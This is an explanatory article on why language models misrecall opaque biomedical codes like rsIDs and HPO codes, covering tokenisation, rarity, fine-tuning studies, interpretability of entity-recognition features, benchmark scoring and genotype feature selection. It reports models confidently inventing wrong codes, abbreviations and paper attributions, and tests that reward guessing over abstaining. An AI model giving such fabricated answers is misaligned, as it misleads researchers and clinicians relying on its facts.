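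The test would need a control, because neighbouring rows in a table often list the same gene and the model could copy it. Researchers could repeat each test with the rsID swapped for one from a different gene. If the model still gave the original gene, it would be relying on the surrounding text. If it gave the original gene only for the real rsID, but couldn't name that gene when asked directly, the problem would be recall. If it couldn't complete even the real row, it most likely never stored the fact.

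## Why is a code harder to recall than a name?

A language model processes a word such as "tremor" as one or two tokens that appear in many contexts in its training data. It processes HP:0001337, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) code for tremor, mostly as groups of digits that also appear in prices, dates and thousands of other codes. Most codes are also much rarer in text than the names they stand for. Both the form of a code and its rarity make it hard to recall, and separating the two effects takes some care.

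### How a model splits an rsID

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser groups digits in threes, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes tokens of up to three digits in OpenAI's recent open models and Meta's newer Llama models. Two Claude models also seem to group digits in threes, counting from the left. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), their token count for a long number rises at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on. Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token.

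The table shows how each approach would split the Parkinson's variant. The splits are illustrative, because tokenisers also differ in how they treat letters and spaces.

| Grouping | Tokens for rs34637584 |
|---|---|
| Up to three digits per token | rs, 346, 375, 84 |
| One digit per token | rs, 3, 4, 6, 3, 7, 5, 8, 4 |

Short codes avoid the problem. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) points out that with three-digit grouping, any number up to 999 can be a single token. But dbSNP has more than a billion records, so almost all of its IDs need more than three digits and take more than one token.

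None of the tokens in the table is specific to this variant. Among numbers of up to nine digits, 1,111,111 start with 346, and 1,111 start with 346375. A model therefore learns nothing about the LRRK2 gene from "346" or "375" alone. It can link the rsID to the gene only through the full sequence of tokens.

One wrong token makes an rsID wrong, but the result still looks valid. If a model is asked for the rsID of G2019S and gets 346 and 375 right but ends with 48 instead of 84, its answer, rs34637548, has the correct format and could easily belong to another variant. dbSNP's *Reference SNP (rs) Report* (2022) lists rs2130184438, so the numbers run past 2.1 billion. With about 1.1 billion records, roughly half the numbers in that range should be in use, though the share will vary along the range. A misspelled disease name, by contrast, rarely becomes the name of a different disease.

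Sometimes the whole code is wrong but still looks plausible. In one example from *SeedBench* (2025), a test of knowledge about crops, the model had to give a rice gene's code in a rice database. The right answer was Os04g0682800, but the model gave GRMZM2G094044, which appears to be a maize gene. It made this mistake even though part of the rice code has a meaning, since "Os" stands for *Oryza sativa*, the Latin name for rice.

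When a model gets a number wrong, some digits are probably more likely to appear than others. Many real-world numbers start with a small digit, so some number tokens are much more common in training text than others. *Benford's Curse* (2025) links this imbalance to the digit bias in models' wrong answers.

There is also some evidence that models retrieve longer answers in later layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the layer at which the correct answer first ranked highly. In Pythia-6.9B, this was layer 15 for one-token answers, but layer 25 for the first token of longer answers. The difference was smaller in Llama 3 8B (layer 20 against layer 25). However, one-token answers tend to be common words, so their frequency may explain part of the difference.

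### The clues in a name

Drug names show how much a model can infer from a name alone. The World Health Organization standardises many of their endings, so a doctor who has never heard of a drug ending in "-cillin" can guess that it is an antibiotic. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models make the same guess about drugs that don't exist. The researchers joined made-up beginnings to real endings, as in "dimicillin", and compared these names with entirely made-up words, such as "dimiglimto".

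In a multiple-choice test that included the option that the drug didn't exist, the models chose the definition that fitted the ending more often for names like dimicillin than for entirely made-up words, and larger models did this more. In a separate test with open questions, models tended to accept even names such as "tablecillin" as real medicines.

Endings also matter in real drug names. Mo and colleagues replaced the beginning, the ending or both in 653 of them and measured how this changed the probability of the right definition. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, reliably distinguished 403 of the names from nonsense, and for 206 of those it relied mainly on the ending. It could therefore appear to have learned about a particular drug when it had learned only what drugs of that type do.

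A model that can't recall a drug can use the ending of its name to guess what type of drug it is, but an rsID gives no such clue. This makes questions about rsIDs harder to answer, but also a better test of memory than questions about drug names.

### Genomic positions and rsIDs

In Lu and Cosgun's test on ten heavily studied genes, such as TP53 and APOE, GPT-4o reached 68% accuracy only when given the genomic position instead of the rsID. GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with 49% accuracy from the position.

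A genomic position is also a long number that the tokeniser splits up, but positions follow the order of the genome, and neighbouring positions usually lie in the same gene. LRRK2 covers roughly positions 40,225,000 to 40,369,000 on chromosome 12. If the tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, every position in this range starts with the token 402 or 403, so the first token is a clue to the gene even for a variant that wasn't in the model's training data.

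Neighbouring variants can have very different rsIDs. According to NCBI, rs3832850 and rs35904656 in the A2M gene are five letters apart, but their numbers differ by more than 32 million. NCBI gives a variant a new number only if its catalogue has no variant of the same type at the same position, but the number itself does not depend on the position.

In rare cases, an rsID contains a hint about the variant. The consecutive numbers rs28937568 and rs28937569 both came from a program that extracted variants from OMIM, a catalogue of genes and genetic diseases. *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?* (2023) notes that document numbers can also reveal that items are related, because of how someone compiled the collection. A model might learn that certain ranges of rsIDs contain many disease variants, but this would seldom be enough to identify a gene.

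The 68% probably overstates how well GPT-4o can match positions to genes. Of the ten genes in the test, only TP53 is on chromosome 17 and only MTHFR is on chromosome 1, so a model could often be correct by naming a famous gene on the right chromosome. This strategy would do badly on variants from all genes, and GPT-4o scored below 2% on random ClinVar variants even when it was given the position. A position helps only if the model has also learned roughly where the gene is.

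### Replacing each rsID with a word

Lu and Cosgun also tested whether splitting rsIDs into several tokens makes them harder to learn. They fine-tuned GPT-4 to give a variant's rsID from its position, using 300 variants, each repeated ten times. GPT-4 learned 64% of the rsIDs. When they replaced each rsID with a single-token word, accuracy rose to 99%.

The words were as unrelated to the variants as the numbers were, so meaning can't explain the improvement. Part of it could have come from the model having fewer tokens to get right. A model that has to produce three number tokens and gets each one right 86% of the time will get the whole rsID right about 64% of the time (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86).

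The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a model with 99% accuracy per token would still get three tokens right 97% of the time. Each token must also have been harder to learn when it was part of a number, probably because different rsIDs share number tokens, while each word was the answer for only one variant.

Lu and Cosgun tested the model on its training data, so the result measures how well it memorised 300 items and doesn't show how it would handle new variants. Replacing rsIDs with words wouldn't work for the whole database, because a separate token for every rsID would require more than 5,000 times as many tokens as the roughly 200,000 in GPT-4o's tokeniser.

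It also tests writing a code rather than reading one. The positions in the questions were still long numbers that the tokeniser split, yet the model reached 99%. A question such as "Which gene is rs34637584 in?" requires the model to read an rsID and write a short gene name, so splitting may do less harm there. But with only 300 variants, the model could usually tell them apart by the chromosome and the first few digits, which would not work with a billion.

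Other runs in the same study suggest how much a pattern helps. When Lu and Cosgun trained GPT-4 to give only the gene for 3,000 variants from 300 genes, it reached 95% accuracy. That was higher than its accuracy on just 300 rsIDs, probably because each gene had ten variants that lay close together. When they trained it on all 13 fields of a ClinVar record at once, including several opaque codes, average accuracy was only about 20%.

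An older experiment, with far more facts, found that single tokens helped less. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, trained small models to memorise statements from Wikidata, such as where a person was born. With one million facts, a model that had a separate token for each possible answer memorised 97%, while one that had to spell out names in pieces memorised 92%. The two designs also differed in other ways, so the gap isn't due to tokenisation alone.

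Heinzerling and Inui found that long, rare names were the hardest to memorise. The model that spelled out names failed on most names that had at least 12 pieces and appeared in at most ten statements. Rare answers were still the hardest to memorise when another version represented each answer as a fixed list of numbers, so that the length of its name made no difference. Most of the errors involved rare answers, with a median of three appearances, while most of the correct predictions involved answers that appeared more than 100 times.

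### Teaching a model biomedical codes

If meaningful wording helps a model recall a code, it should also help the model learn new ones. Pericharla and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 200 name-code pairs from each of three vocabularies: gene symbols, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) and the Gene Ontology. Gene symbols often resemble the name of the protein, as with TP53 for "tumor protein p53", but the codes in the two ontologies don't resemble their terms.

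The researchers phrased each pair as five different questions and trained the model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. They tested it on those pairs and on pairs they had left out. The table shows accuracy before and after training, calculated from their counts of answers gained, lost and unchanged.

| Task | Trained pairs, before | Trained pairs, after | Unseen pairs, before | Unseen pairs, after |
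|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 2.5% | 79.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Protein name to gene symbol | 71.0% | 93.5% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 26.0% | 70.5% | 22.7% | 30.6% |

The model memorised most of the Gene Ontology codes in its training set, but its accuracy fell on codes outside that set, as we should expect with opaque codes. Only the gene tasks improved noticeably on unseen pairs.

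Even there, the net gain was about 8 percentage points, smaller than the paper's headline figure of 13.9%. The headline figure is the share of unseen gene symbols for which the model newly gave the right protein name, and it leaves out the 6.0% that the model had previously got right and now got wrong. From protein name to gene symbol, the net gain was about 2 points.

Pericharla and colleagues attribute the improvement to the meaning in gene symbols. They compared the model's internal representations of terms and codes using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Protein names scored 0.54 on average with their own gene symbols and 0.48 with other symbols. For the two sets of opaque codes, the right code was no more similar to a term than the wrong ones were. The difference for gene symbols is small, and some of it may come from letters that the symbol and the name share.

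Frequency could also explain much of the difference between vocabularies. In PubMed Central's biomedical papers, the sampled gene symbols appeared about 1,900 times each on average, Gene Ontology codes about 17 times and HPO codes about once. Because gene symbols are both much more common and more meaningful than the codes, this comparison can't separate the effects of frequency and meaning.

The two kinds of opaque code, HPO and Gene Ontology, show the effect of frequency more clearly because both consist of two letters, a colon and seven digits, so tokenisers should treat them much alike. The HPO terms were mentioned about 23,000 times each, compared with 7,500 for the Gene Ontology terms. Yet the model learned far more Gene Ontology codes, which suggests that mentions of the code matter more than mentions of the term.

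A model can learn many HPO codes through fine-tuning. In a follow-up study, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned the same model on 800 HPO terms with nearly the same settings, and accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9% in 20 epochs. They left out terms that curators had never used to describe a disease, which make up about 40% of the vocabulary. They also trained on four times as many pairs as the earlier study, so the weights went through about four times as many updates, although the model saw each pair equally often. Either difference could explain much of the improvement, so the earlier failure is weak evidence that rare codes are hard to learn.

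The model learned codes sooner if it already partly knew them. Before training the model, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 of its answers for each term and counted a code as partly known if at least one answer was right. The model learned these codes after 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. By the end of training, it had learned 98% of the partly known codes and 70% of the others.

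The model also learned a code faster if the code appeared more often in papers or if curators had used the term for more diseases. The frequency of the term itself had no detectable effect.

The half-known codes also explain how training can appear to extend to unseen terms. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained a model on 400 Gene Ontology terms and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. At some point during training, it got 22 of them (5.8%) right. These were mostly codes it had already produced occasionally in the sampling, so training probably made stored codes easier to recall rather than teaching the model to infer new ones.

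The model could recall 43 Gene Ontology codes before this training, but it got 24 of them wrong at some point during the training. Most of these 24 were outside the training set. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on one batch of codes should therefore check that it can still recall the others.

### Separating opacity, tokenisation and rarity

An rsID is opaque, splits into several tokens and usually appears in very little text, so a wrong answer about one rsID doesn't show which of these caused the error. The best evidence that opacity matters is that GPT-4o did better with positions than with rsIDs. Both are long numbers, and exact positions probably don't appear in text more often than rsIDs, so neither tokenisation nor rarity easily explains the difference. The most likely explanation is that positions follow an order and rsIDs don't.

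The single-word experiment is the best evidence that tokenisation makes codes harder to recall, because it kept the variants and the number of repetitions the same. It shows a large effect, but only for writing codes and only in a small test.

Rarity is probably the main obstacle for most rsIDs, because enough repetition can overcome the other two. In the test by Bombieri and colleagues, GPT-4 scored perfectly on some groups of common Gene Ontology codes, even though these codes are opaque and several tokens long. But better tokenisation can't teach a model a pairing it has never read.

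It is less clear how to measure rarity when an item has several names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy for a name rises with both the frequency of that name and the total frequency of all the item's names. Papers that call a variant G2019S might therefore help a model answer questions that call it rs34637584.

This help is limited, even between ordinary names. In the same study, the open model Pythia-12B was only modestly good at judging whether two names referred to the same thing. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* that swapping brand and generic drug names lowered models' scores on medical questions by 1% to 10%.

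A model has even less information to use when one of the names is a code, because it can connect rs34637584 with G2019S only through text that contains both.

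## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

A model that has never read which gene an rsID belongs to can't reliably name the right one, but it could write "I don't know", so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it names a wrong one. Models also guess at abbreviations, which can be as opaque as database codes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. None declined to answer, and all three were wrong: ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude named an investment fund.

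After pretraining alone, a model guesses because it has learned to continue text plausibly. Developers then train chatbots to decline questions they can't answer, but this works much better for some questions than for others. One reason is that a familiar name can trigger an answer even when the model lacks the relevant fact. Another is that most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

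### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that some models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. They studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature is active on only a small share of text, and people can often recognise what it responds to.

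The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other, and found some in the middle layers that distinguished the groups for all four types of entity. One is active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

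To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while asking the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time, while removing it from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could still cause a hallucination. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened this feature.

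The removal experiment is the best evidence that the model uses this signal in ordinary conversation. In the other experiments, the researchers added a push about twice as large as the model's normal internal activity, so those experiments show only what the feature can do under extreme conditions. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

A model's internal activity can also indicate that its answer is likely to be wrong, even when the model gives that answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, that tends to be active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. They measured it just before the model began to answer and excluded every question the model declined. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the feature would tell them apart about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is too weak to catch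 most errors, but it is information about errors that the model did not use.

Asking the model directly was less useful. When the team asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it had got completely wrong.

### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, seems to decline to answer by default. Its "can't answer" features are active at the start of any conversation, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When researchers strengthened the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport.

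This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The features for known entities were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they prevented the refusal. When researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

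These features are only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

Neither set of experiments used database codes, so we can only infer how the mechanism would respond to an rsID. The format itself could cause false recognition. Many papers contain "rs" followed by digits, often near the name of a gene, so a model is often trained to predict a gene after such a string. If the format triggers recognition regardless of the particular number, an rsID that the model has never read would suppress the refusal just as a famous one does.

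Codes may also bypass the mechanism. In Haiku, a feature for first names helps activate the unknown-name features, and an rsID contains no first name. The model would then lack one of the signals that make it decline, even if it hadn't mistaken the code for a familiar one.

Researchers could test this by measuring the features on three groups of numbers: rsIDs that an open model can match to a gene, real rsIDs that it can't, and numbers too high for dbSNP to have issued. If the known-entity feature is active on all three groups, the format alone is enough to trigger it. If neither feature responds to any of them, codes probably bypass the mechanism. A small model like Gemma 2 2B might match too few rsIDs to genes to fill the first group, so the test would need a larger model.

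### Why guessing pays on most tests

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 5% chance of guessing each of the remaining 40. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses and, on average, scores 62% and gives 38 false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however low the model's confidence, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

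They found a real example in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular politician was vice president. The table shows how the models did when the prompt contained nothing about scoring.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy did not come from more knowledge. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

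GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered about 62% of the questions on top of those it had already answered, which raised right answers by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9. Assuming its other answers stayed about the same, only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten widely used tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors. This scoring conflicts with OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

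Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so these tests have plausibly encouraged guessing. But this doesn't show how much of the guessing they cause. To measure that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models and give only one credit for abstaining.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

A simple remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

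*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. The last column of the table shows the result of answering with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty, *L* | Answer only above | Average score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

For rsIDs, even a small penalty for wrong answers should make declining the better choice. GPT-4o named the right gene for fewer than 2% of random ClinVar variants, so with a penalty of 0.03 points per wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining them all. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that answered every question and got 2% right would average −0.96.

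A test can produce the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, giving 0.75 for "I don't know" sets the same confidence threshold as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess at an abbreviation may do little harm, while a wrong guess at a variant could affect a diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the scoring in each question. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and decline when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

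The rule works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. If it estimates a 95% chance when the true figure is 60%, it will answer at every penalty in the table and lose points at the two highest.

### Four models with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA in February 2026, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers the question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree.

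In the first part of the experiment, the prompt didn't mention scoring. Each share of wrong answers below is the difference between two published scores, so it may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
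| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and one third from Opus. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Opus had the lowest accuracy partly because it declined to answer about a third of the questions, while the others declined fewer than 10%. With a prompt that required an answer, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while that of the other three models changed by at most one percentage point.

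In the second part, the prompt told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, with values equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In all but one case, raising the credit made a model abstain more. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention scoring to 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With scoring in the prompt, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, abstaining has no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

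The models were given the rule, but they were too confident to follow it well and didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

The experiment shows that stating the penalty changes how much models abstain and which methods look worthwhile. Nobody trained a model in this study, so it doesn't show that training on such tests could cure overconfidence. Users also rarely state a penalty in their questions, so a model has to estimate how harmful an error would be.

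### Questions that a model should decline

Researchers can test whether a model will decline to answer by asking about things that don't exist, such as the made-up gene in *PGxQA* or the drug "tablecillin", because any factual answer would be wrong.

In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues tested 57 models on 200 invented names for bacteria. They made four sets of 50 names, each with a different mixture of real and invented parts.

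| How the team made the name | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Blue Apple |
| Two Latin words | Corpus magnum |
| Real genus, invented species | Escherichia phantasmus |
| Invented genus, real species | Pseudobacterium coli |

The models only rated their own knowledge of each bacterium as "limited", "intermediate" or "extensive", and two of the three prompts also let them answer "NA". The best models answered "intermediate" or "extensive" in at most 0.5% of cases, and the worst in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a hallucination, the range is from about 0.5% to 92%. This stricter count is partly unfair because one prompt had no "NA" option, so "limited" was the lowest rating available.

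A model that always reported having no knowledge would get a perfect score on invented names, so Münch and colleagues also asked about thousands of real species. They compared each model's ratings with the number of Google results for the species. A well-calibrated model should rate its knowledge of *E. coli* higher than its knowledge of a species that hardly anyone has written about.

The low rates for the best models show that a model can tell that a scientific name is unfamiliar, but it might still answer a question about an unfamiliar rsID. Asking a model only how much it knows draws attention to the possibility that it doesn't know, while "Which gene is rs34637584 in?" implies that there is an answer. An invented species name may also contain an odd word, whereas any string of digits after "rs" looks normal.

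The type of question matters too. In *GeneTuring*, models said they could not answer far more often when asked to match DNA to a genome than when asked to convert Ensembl codes to gene symbols. One possible reason is that texts about matching DNA usually mention the software that does it, so a model can learn that the task needs software. Texts with Ensembl codes often print the gene symbol beside the code, which would teach a model to answer with a symbol. *GeneTuring* didn't test this explanation.

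### How often current models decline

The latest figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law, science and software. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Its hallucination rate is defined unusually, as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right, gets nine wrong and declines one has a hallucination rate of 90%, even though only 9% of its replies are false.

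In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Carbon had the best net score, 54, compared with 46 for Fable. From these figures we can estimate how Carbon and Fable handled all the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
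|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable gave more correct answers, but it also gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If their answers stayed the same, Carbon would score higher than Fable only with a penalty above about 0.54.

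Models can improve at abstaining without losing accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. The questions were revised in October, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

These rates are averages over many subjects, and a model that declines one kind of question may guess at another. A low hallucination rate on general knowledge is a reason to expect fewer invented answers about rsIDs, but a geneticist can't infer from it how often a model will decline rsID questions.

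## What goes wrong when a prediction relies on recalled facts?

The harm a falsely recalled fact does to a prediction depends largely on which variants or genes are involved. Models do well when a few famous variants or genes are enough to get the answer, but often fail when the answer depends on a gene that few papers discuss.

### How memory enters a prediction

Researchers use a model's memory in several ways, and some leave more room than others for data to correct a mistake.

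| What the model does | What a false or missing fact can do | Can data correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks which variables to keep | A useful variable is dropped | No, because later steps never see that variable |
| Builds new variables from existing ones | A new variable has nothing to do with the outcome | Partly, because training can give it a small weight |
| Sets prior weights, which are starting estimates of how useful each variable is | A useful variable starts at a disadvantage | Yes, with enough examples |
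| Ranks candidate genes | The gene responsible ends up low on the list | Only if someone tests genes further down |

Researchers can gain the most from a model's memory when they have few examples to learn from, but a small dataset is also least able to correct errors in what the model recalls.

*LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) presents a general method for picking variables by name. A language model reads the name of a variable, such as "blood pressure", and the outcome to predict, such as heart failure, and scores the variable from 0 to 1. The researchers then train an ordinary statistical model on the highest-scoring variables. They also had the language model rank all the variables at once or add them one at a time, and with GPT-4 all three approaches worked about equally well.

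Without seeing the training data, GPT-4 often chose variables as well as LASSO, a standard statistical method that drops variables by shrinking their weights to zero. It also did well on datasets published after its own training ended, because it could use general knowledge about what the variable names mean.

A table whose columns are rsIDs offers no such help, so the model needs to have memorised something about each variant. Jeong and colleagues warn that their method may not work in very specialised fields or when column names are uninformative. They also describe an earlier method, LMPriors, which asked GPT-3 whether to use each variable and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". A researcher could turn these probabilities into prior weights, but for rsIDs they would still depend on what the model had memorised about each variant.

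Later results are mixed. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, found that statistical methods generally chose better variables than two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, although the larger Llama model came closer. The statistical methods had access to how each variable related to the outcome, while the language models were given only names and summary figures. But *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining a language model with reinforcement learning gave 76.7% accuracy on one medical dataset, compared with 71.6% without the language model.

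A false belief about a variable can do more damage than having no information. When Memar and colleagues attached names to the wrong columns in a dataset of house prices, the variables Qwen chose explained 54% of the variation in price. Its choices explained 89% with the right names and about 85% with the names hidden. But averaged over three datasets, wrong names led to slightly better results than hidden ones.

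### How FREEFORM chooses and combines variants

FREEFORM applies the same idea to genetic variants. *Knowledge-Driven Feature Selection and Engineering for Genotype Data with Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on two tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. One was to predict which of five broad ancestry groups a person belongs to, using data on 2,403 people and 8,688 variants with rsIDs. The other was to predict hereditary hearing loss, using data on 1,209 people and 144 variants with HGVS names.

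The system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives the names of the variants, narrows down the list and picks fifteen that should help predict the trait. It sees no data about any person at this stage, so the choice rests entirely on what it remembers.
2. It then receives data on up to 16 people whose ancestry or hearing status is known. The prompt gives each variant's identifier and how many copies of the less common form the person has, in the style of "rs671 is 1".
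3. GPT-4o reasons in writing about the variants and proposes new variables that combine them. A new variable could be a rule, such as whether a person has at least one copy of two different variants, or the product of two counts.
4. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a Python function that adds the new variables to the data. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
5. The system repeats the process of building variables 20 times, with different random samples of people, and trains a classifier on each result. It then combines the 20 classifiers.

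The table shows GPT-4o's results with few training examples. AUC measures how well a prediction separates groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression and random forest are two standard classifiers.

| Task | Training examples | What GPT-4o did | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | 20 | Chose variants | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Ancestry | 20 | Built new variables | 0.957 | 0.953 |
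| Hearing loss | 16 | Chose variants | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Hearing loss | 16 | Built new variables | 0.514 | 0.543 |

LASSO needed data from 80 people to predict ancestry as well as GPT-4o's choice of variants did with data from 10, but the predictions for hearing loss were barely better than chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had learned about few of the hearing-loss variants.

### Why famous variants were enough for ancestry

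GPT-4o could do well on the ancestry task by recalling facts about a small share of the 8,688 variants, as long as those variants were informative, because it needed only fifteen. It can name the gene for fewer than 2% of random ClinVar variants, but even 2% of 8,688 would be about 174. At the same rate, it would recall facts about only about three of the 144 hearing-loss variants.

Some of the most informative ancestry variants were in the data because GPT-4o had suggested them. The curated dataset lacked several well-known variants, so Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o for fifteen suggestions and restored the missing ones from the original database. These included rs671, which is common in East Asia and rare elsewhere. When GPT-4o later chose from the full list, it selected most of them again, while the statistical methods did not. Lee and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4o's advantage to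 these variants.

The statistical methods had access to the same variants, so GPT-4o's advantage is real. But the test measured how well GPT-4o does when the data contain variants it is known to remember. A classifier trained only on GPT-4o's fifteen suggestions had an AUC of 0.94 with 20 people, about the same as the full selection process. We can't tell from this how well FREEFORM would work for a trait without well-known variants, and the hearing-loss result is a reason to doubt that it would work well.

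Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models may be especially prone to hallucinate about variants, but criticise *GeneTuring* for testing random ones. Random sampling is a poor guide to performance on famous variants. Lee and colleagues instead compared what several models knew about rs671, and found a hallucination only in Llama 2 7B, a small older model. This is weak support for their conclusion that language models have "robust knowledge of genetic variants", because rs671 is one of the best-known variants in human genetics and so a poor guide to performance on the rest.

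Adding each variant's gene name to the prompt made no meaningful difference to FREEFORM's results. The researchers suggest that the model may already have learned this information. However, they ran the test on variants that a language model had selected, which are probably the ones it had learned most about, so the test doesn't show whether gene names would help with variants the model had never learned about.

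### A worked example with 20 variants

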